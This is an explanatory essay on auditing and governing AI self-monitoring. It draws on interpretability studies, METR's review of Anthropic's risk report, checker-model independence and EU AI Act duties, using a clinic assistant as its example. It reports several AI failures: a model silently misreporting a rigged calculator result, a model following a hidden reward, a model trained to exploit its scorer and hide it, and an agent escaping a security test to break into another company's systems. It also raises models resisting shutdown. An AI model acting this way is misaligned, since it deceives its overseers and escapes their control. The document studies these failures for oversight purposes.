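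The score is also an average over everything in the hidden state. At 0.7, the description doesn't account for 30% of the variation, and a belief that is very important to an auditor might be a small part of the total. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the score rose, presumably because the two copies had developed a private code. The finished versions show little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

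The verbalizer is a capable language model, so its descriptions might include guesses about things the hidden state doesn't contain. The team therefore trusts themes that recur across neighbouring tokens more than specific details, and looks for confirmation by other means. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It gave the user 491 as the answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that result. A separate method, which traces how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

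The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The team took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive. That interpretation seems reasonable, but it relies on descriptions that are often wrong in their details.

Editing a description gives stronger evidence that it captures something real. In another experiment, a formula in the prompt gave a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt hidden states from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Without such an intervention, a description can mention an influence without showing whether it affected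 the outcome, as *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* also notes.

The team then tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI investigator that could only talk to the model and read the descriptions found the cause. But descriptions from a later layer never mentioned the scoring system, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the cause.

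Both copies start as the model under study, so they may share its blind spots. According to *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues found this problem in activation oracles, which are related tools that answer questions about hidden states. They built oracles from two models, one with a planted fixation on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own model's fixation and detect the other's. This doesn't always happen, since the verbalizer in the Haiku result started as a copy of the model it exposed. An auditor should still try a reader built from a different model.

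Most outsiders cannot use this method on the leading commercial models. Anthropic released its code and trained versions for several open models, but only Anthropic can run the method on Claude. The method also takes a lot of compute because the verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so auditors have to sample from long transcripts and may miss the important part.

### When another model does the checking

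The clinic could have a second model check the assistant's answers, which requires no access to hidden states. This helps only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which is about AI systems that write, defend and attack software, treats the independence of two systems as something to measure rather than infer from who made them.

Let b(x) be the chance that the assistant gets question x wrong, and t(x) the chance that the checker misses the error. If, for any given question, the two fail independently, the share of answers that are wrong and get through is

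P(escape) = average of b × average of t + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the questions that are hard for the assistant are also hard for the checker. Suppose half the questions are about common medicines, where the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and the checker misses 5% of errors. The other half are about rare medicines, where both rates are 35%. Each rate averages 20% across the two halves, so someone who assumed independence would expect 4% of answers to be wrong and go undetected. The true figure is 6.25%, the average of 0.25% for common medicines and 12.25% for rare ones.

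Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio divides the actual figure by the expected one:

ρ = P(escape) / (assistant's error rate × checker's miss rate)

Here the ratio is 6.25 / 4, or about 1.6, where 1 would mean independence. The manager can estimate it by having a pharmacist write wrong answers to a representative set of questions and mixing them with the assistant's answers. If the checker misses 20% of the pharmacist's errors but 31% of the assistant's, the ratio is again about 1.6.

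In this example the models fail together only because rare medicines are hard. Models trained on the same text may also have picked up the same false information, and buying the checker from another company doesn't prevent this. Ghanem cites a study in which nine models from several companies made broadly the same programming errors, another in which a majority vote among five models gave less than half the improvement it would have if their errors had been independent, and evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. These results concern pairs and groups of models, so the larger claim that systems which build, defend and attack software all fail together remains a hypothesis.

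A check that doesn't use a language model can be more independent. A database of drug interactions doesn't rely on the assistant's information about ibuprofen, though it covers only the interactions someone entered. The nurse could also check the answer, but Ghanem warns that people who read a machine's judgment first tend to adopt its assumptions, so the nurse should form her own view before seeing the assistant's confidence.

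Checkers can also test an agent's behavior against written rules. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model that reads a conversation once, then answers many questions about it separately, each with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". It can answer 1,000 questions in under two seconds. The clinic could use it to check whether the assistant cited a source, or whether it opened the blood test it claims to have read. The model can't determine whether the assistant was 90% sure, because it checks only the record. It also answers "not applicable" when the record doesn't show whether a rule was followed, so a clinic that treated that answer as a pass would miss some problems.

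The checker's training labels came from language models. In a blind audit of 69 of these labels, 88% matched the majority judgment of human judges.

Pitis and colleagues suggest sending selected cases to a larger model. That works poorly if the checker is confident when it is wrong. Suppose it misses ten of 50 real violations, eight of them with high confidence. If only the uncertain cases go to the larger model, it can catch at most two of those ten. The checker is monitoring itself when it selects which cases to send, so the clinic would need to verify its confidence too.

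### Is it the same model?

All of this evidence is about the tested model, which may not be the one answering patients. A supplier can replace a model without changing its name. Asking the model won't help, because Variengien found that models often don't know which version they are.

The clinic needs a record of everything that could affect the answers, including the weights, their numerical precision, the standing instructions, the sampling settings and any tools or documents the model uses. The usual record for the weights is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single number. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers can check the hash itself, but one that uses a commercial service can't, because it never sees the file.

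The same weights can behave differently depending on how the model is run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their experiment with even and odd numbers was sensitive to sampling settings and appeared not to replicate when they used Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's public service. An auditor who tested only one set-up could have been wrong about the other.

Regular retesting can catch unannounced changes. If an update alters 3% of answers, rerunning 100 representative questions has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered answer. This works only if the answers don't also vary at random, and it doesn't show whether self-monitoring got worse. After a change, the clinic should repeat the full confidence test and, as Ghanem advises, measure the checker's independence again.

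Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee about which model ran. The supplier publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a fingerprint. It then sends a mathematical proof with each answer, showing that a model with those weights produced that output from the given input. The clinic can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the tester recorded the same commitment, the clinic knows its answers come from the weights that passed.

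Such a proof can't show that the weights are any good. A model that always outputs "90% sure" would also produce valid proofs. The proof covers only the computation that its designers included, so it would still be valid if other software changed the patient's question before it reached the model, or if the model was given an out-of-date record. Producing a proof also generally takes far more computation than running the model, which makes it impractical for large models in everyday use. An alternative that takes less computation is a processor that signs a statement of which software it loaded, but then the clinic has to trust the processor's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine.

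Many of these questions are about how an organisation works. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit, which examines a system's results, from assurance, which also examines the process behind them. In its approach, reviewers interview everyone from managers to users. At the clinic, they might ask who can switch the model and whether the nurse would be told.

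### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

One of the most prominent outside checks so far concerned the risk that Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by covertly pursuing their own aims, a broader question than confidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Part of this argument relies on how the models behaved in tests, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

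METR published its review on 20 October and based it solely on the internal version of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call the review "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the models' alignment training and to Anthropic's safeguards. Relying mainly on the models' limited capabilities is a sensible way around the circularity, because a model that can't do something is safe in that respect whether or not it is honest. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. It also depends on measuring what a model can do, and METR had been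 unable to find the upper limit of Mythos 5's capabilities with its own tasks.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. A rating of "low" is weak evidence if a more dangerous model might well have received the same rating under those methods. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

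The review is also limited to the models Anthropic had on 15 July. By October the company had released newer ones, and METR's conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company to check it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR does sometimes disagree with Anthropic, which suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever it is shown. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier report didn't adequately support its claim of "very low" risk from AI that automates research. But such disagreement doesn't address Gyges's points about staffing and authority.

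METR's access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Because the two reviews covered different risks, we can't tell how much the extra access affected the conclusions.

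Even if reviewers get better access, everyone else still has to rely on their judgement. Cotra, who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise to verify cleanly. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and see which evaluators do careful work. For the clinic's assistant, this would mean publishing the test questions, the marked answers and the confidence ratings along with the verdict.

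## Who is accountable for relying on a model's self-monitoring?

Suppose outsiders have thoroughly checked the clinic's assistant, but it gives 95% confidence that a drug is safe for a patient, and the drug harms her. Somebody has to explain why the clinic sent her that answer without a nurse reading it, compensate her, and decide whether to keep sending answers this way. The assistant can't do any of this, however accurately it reports its confidence.

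### Why good self-monitoring doesn't make a model accountable

A model has no money or insurance to pay damages, and nobody can sanction it as a licensing board can sanction a nurse. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) treats this lack of sanctions as the main difference between delegating to a person and delegating to a model. A nurse knows before she answers that she could lose her job over a careless reply, and this can affect what she says. Engineers can retrain a model, restrict its tools or switch it off after a mistake, but the model had no career at stake when it produced the answer. The argument doesn't depend on people being more reliable than models or on models lacking consciousness.

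A model can also predict consequences without bearing them. In DeBardeleben's example, an agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation may predict that loosening an error tolerance will hide a real fault, and loosen it anyway because its task is to make the simulation finish. Self-monitoring has the same limit. An assistant may accurately report a 30% chance that its medical advice is wrong, but the patient, not the assistant, bears the harm if it is.

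The assistant also has no authority over its own use. It can withhold a doubtful answer, but only under a rule that somebody else chose. It can't set the clinic's cut-off at 90% or stop the clinic from using it for children's doses. Even if it recommended such a change, a person would have to approve it.

Blaming a model can draw attention away from the people who chose how to use it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It took about 17,600 actions over several days, without a person directing each one. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the task OpenAI had given it. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced attacks, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed.

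Perhaps none of this is new. Nobody holds an autopilot accountable, and the law instead holds manufacturers and operators responsible. DeBardeleben accepts much of this but replies that liability takes effect after the harm, so something else has to stop a bad action beforehand, such as narrow permissions or a second approval for risky steps.

This argument may understate how early liability affects decisions. The clinic's manager knows when she sets the cut-off that she may have to defend it, so she has a reason to choose it carefully. But that one decision would make her responsible for thousands of replies that she will never read, so she needs much better evidence than the nurse did when she took responsibility for each reply individually.

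Developers could try to give models a stake in the outcome, for instance by training them to value staying in use. DeBardeleben warns that such a model might hide its defects or resist shutdown. It would also have a reason to stop admitting doubt, just as punishing models for confessing would discourage confessions.

### Running a system below its technical ability

Organisations often allow people to do less than they are capable of, as when a trainee surgeon who could operate alone still needs permission. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this idea to AI agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate each system's technical capability from C1 to C5 and its permitted autonomy from A1 to A5. Capability sets only an upper limit on autonomy. At A2 the system gives advice and people act on it. At A3 the system acts under supervision, and people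 must be able to approve its actions, reverse them or limit the damage. At A4 people set goals and limits but don't approve individual steps.

One of the company's systems helps engineers who run oil and gas wells and must review about 20,000 field reports each year. It can query databases, interpret equipment drawings and calculate the size of equipment a well needs. The team rates it C3, which would allow A3, but runs it at A2 because its conclusions often depend on engineers' unwritten knowledge, nobody can check them against an independent source of truth, and a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once it is in the well.

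A second system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The team rates it C4 but runs it at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. It has more freedom than the first system partly because people can check its output and reverse its repairs.

In this framework, self-monitoring counts as capability, since Zheng and colleagues list monitoring and adaptation among the abilities of a C5 system. Better self-monitoring could therefore raise the limit on what the company might permit, but the company wouldn't have to permit more. Zheng and colleagues also say that no agent should have more autonomy than the organisation is prepared to be accountable for.

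The clinic's assistant is at A2 while the nurse reads every answer. If it sent answers straight to patients, it would be closer to A4, since nobody would approve each message and a patient can't undo taking a tablet. The manager's proposal is therefore a large transfer of control on this scale, though she may see it as a way to save the nurse some reading.

The ExxonMobil cases illustrate the method but don't show that it improves safety, because Zheng and colleagues don't compare outcomes at different levels of autonomy. Keeping a good system at a low level of autonomy also has a drawback, since people make mistakes too.

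### What should license a deployment?

Some people think nobody should use a model for important decisions until they can explain how it works internally. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, reject this and argue that permission should depend on "calibrated verification" of a particular use. They list six requirements:

- a defined domain of use
- checks that are independent of the developer
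- monitoring after release
- a named party who is accountable
- a way for affected people to challenge decisions
- a procedure for withdrawing the system.

They give two main reasons. First, a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks, so evidence about one use may not apply to another. In an experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks, but on one complex task those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Second, societies already license experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. A surgeon needs training, exams and supervised practice, and she can lose her licence, but she doesn't have to explain how her brain reaches a judgement.

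Konrad and colleagues give each requirement a score v_i of 1 if a deployment d meets and documents it, and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six:

VC_min(d) = min_i v_i(d)

If the clinic meets every requirement except having a procedure for withdrawing the assistant, its average score is 5/6, or 83%. But its minimum score is zero, so it may not go ahead.

This rule is very strict. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which the documents for only 62 included a prospective study of how the device performs after release. Some of the others may have monitoring that the documents don't mention, but taken literally, the rule could block about nine in ten of these devices, including useful ones.

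Critics can also point out that a model with a hidden aim might pass every behavioural test, so the problem would show only in its hidden states. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting a model's internals is necessary where nothing else gives a reliable signal, but deny that it is enough. They cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well a model's internals revealed hazards and how well its answers dealt with them.

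That gap proves less than they suggest, because a regulator who finds a hazard inside a model can refuse permission without knowing how to repair it. Interpretability could therefore justify a veto in some cases even if it can't justify approval. Their main point still holds for the clinic, since a reassuring reading of the assistant's hidden states wouldn't show the manager whether a 90% cut-off is safe for children or who would answer for a mistake.

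Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, give the model's own signals a larger role. They want AI systems to use information about their own states and outputs to decide what to do next. They describe each such decision as

e_t = (z_t, a_t, h_t → h_{t+1})

Here z_t is a signal, such as "60% sure", and a_t is the action it leads to, such as referring the question to the nurse. The last term is the resulting change in the system's state, such as a stored note that this drug needs extra care. Ji and colleagues say that such decisions become accountable only with support from outside the model. People need an interface that makes the signal understandable, a workflow that carries out the action, and a way to inspect the decision, challenge it and find out who is responsible.

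One example is an automated system that turns down a loan applicant and then has to advise him. It could tell him how much more he would need to earn to be accepted. That figure might be correct under the system's formula but useless to him if he has no realistic way to earn more, and the lender might change the formula before he reapplies. So the system should assess its own advice, then decide whether to present it, qualify it, pass it to a person or withhold it. The applicant also needs a way to contest the decision, which requires an institution that will hear him.

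But if accountability for the signals comes from institutions, the institutions seem to do most of the governing. A table of past error rates might serve them just as well as a model's self-monitoring. Ji and colleagues say that by self-governance they mean a function that can be spread across models, tools, people and organisations. This weakens their claim, because almost any well-run organisation that uses AI could then count as self-governing.

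They give a better reply in their list of common failures, which includes audits and checklists that don't signal when someone should step in. The clinic could use a table of error rates to send every question about a rare drug to the nurse, but it couldn't use the table to pick out the one bad answer about a common drug. A model's confidence can sometimes identify that answer, but the clinic would need to test whether it does so well enough.

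The two positions are largely compatible, since an organisation could require calibrated verification and make good use of a model's signals. Neither paper tests its proposal in a real deployment. Konrad and colleagues' rule is more useful for deciding whether to deploy at all, because it gives definite conditions for refusing. Ji and colleagues explain what a confidence signal needs to be useful, but not when an organisation should reject a system.

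### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both must be people or organisations, so a model can't be either.

The Act's main duties for "high-risk" systems don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, and Annex I can cover AI in medical devices. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU)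 2026/1744* (2026), delays to technical standards and national preparations made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Once these duties apply, providers will have to build systems that can log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, they will also have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare in the instructions what that level is and how they measured it. Article 14, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. They should also be able to interpret the system's outputs, override them and interrupt the system, according to another law firm, DLA Piper.

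The European Commission's *Article 26* would set the clinic's own duties. The clinic would have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it had reason to think that using the system as instructed might pose a risk, it would have to inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It would also have to keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

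None of these provisions explicitly requires anyone to test self-monitoring. A provider could declare 90% accuracy without checking whether the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The duties arguably imply such a test when people rely on a confidence score, because a nurse who sees "93% sure" can't interpret it properly unless somebody has measured how often such answers are right. This reading seems sensible, but a provider could dispute it until standards or courts settle the matter.

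Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Digital Omnibus also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and the amended Act treats that office as part of the Commission. The Commission could use an evaluation to test how well a model reports its own errors, but it isn't required to. A test of the general model also wouldn't show whether the clinic had chosen a suitable cut-off.

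In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to test a model's self-monitoring. It emphasises risk management, documentation and oversight, as Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) note in *SAFESHIELD*. A company can still make such a framework binding on its own staff. ExxonMobil built its internal review process on NIST's framework, with risk questionnaires and trained advisers, and had used the process for two years when Zheng and colleagues wrote their paper.

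### A missed referral

Suppose the clinic is in the EU, the high-risk rules already apply, and the assistant now also does triage. It answers simple messages itself and refers the rest to a nurse. On a Friday evening a man of 58 writes that he has had indigestion since lunch and feels sweaty. The assistant treats this as heartburn and suggests an antacid instead of referring him to a nurse. He is having a heart attack, and the delay causes lasting damage to his heart.

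Several failures could have led to this. The assistant may have put the probability of heartburn at 93%, above the cut-off of 90%. Or it may have put it at only 70%, and faulty software ignored the cut-off. Or it may have sent the nurse an alert but replied before she had time to read it.

An accurate warning is of little use if nothing acts on it. Zhou and colleagues showed this by testing SAFESHIELD, a safety system built around a small language model, on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The system blocked 81.5% of the harmful requests when a rejection by its first check stopped the request. It blocked only 54% when the check made and recorded the same decisions but nothing enforced them.

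SAFESHIELD keeps a "Decision Trace" for each request, which records the type of decision, the rule applied, the evidence used, the outcome, and details such as the time. The trace includes decisions to let a request through, whereas a log of referrals alone would have no entry for this patient. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs typically cover inputs, outputs and errors but not who had authority at each point, when anyone exercised oversight or who owned the final decision.

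The investigation would need to put different questions to each party:

| Party | Questions | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Did it test whether confidence falls on serious cases that look minor? Did it warn the clinic about any weakness? | Test cases and results by symptom; error rates at each confidence level; instructions for use; version history; earlier incident reports |
| Deployer (the clinic) | Why did it let the assistant keep cases, and why at 90%? Did it check any of the cases the assistant kept? | Signed approval with reasons for the cut-off; local test results; checks on a random sample of kept cases; logs; rules for suspending use |
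| Reviewer (the nurse) | Did the case reach her? Could she overrule the assistant, and did she have time to? | Alerts and what they showed; her workload that evening; her decisions and overrides; a written statement of her authority |
| Auditor | Do the original records support the others' accounts? Did any earlier audit cover this use? | Logs of kept and referred cases; exact model version and settings; test methods; the earlier audit's scope and reservations |

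If the case never reached the nurse, she can't be responsible for failing to correct it. Even if it did, the clinic shouldn't assume that she could have stepped in. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025) lists two common mistakes, assuming that human operators have the authority to decide and that they have suitable means to override the system. An organisation chart with her name on it would prove little. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the evidence that counts includes a named reviewer, her authority to decide, what triggers her involvement, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

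If the log shows 70%, whoever maintains the referral software has the most to explain. If it shows 93%, the developer's tests matter most. The developer may never have tested heart attacks that resemble indigestion, or it may have done so and warned against using the assistant for such symptoms, in which case the clinic ignored the warning. Whatever the log shows, the clinic must justify letting the assistant keep cases without a person reading them, which it may be able to do if it tested the system carefully.

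Even a well-calibrated assistant is wrong about seven times in 100 when its confidence is 93%, so one such error wouldn't prove that its self-monitoring had failed. The auditor would have to check many similar cases. The confidence might be accurate but the cut-off far too low for possible heart attacks. Whoever approved the cut-off would be accountable for that mistake, since better self-monitoring wouldn't have corrected it.

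The Act counts serious harm to a person's health as a "serious incident" if an AI system's malfunction leads to it, even indirectly. The clinic would have to tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. In this case the harm became clear quickly, so the logs would still exist. If the assistant had kept a case of early cancer, the patient might not have found out for a year, and a clinic that stored its logs for only six months would have deleted the evidence by then. Article 26 also requires a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose, so six months is probably too short for triage.
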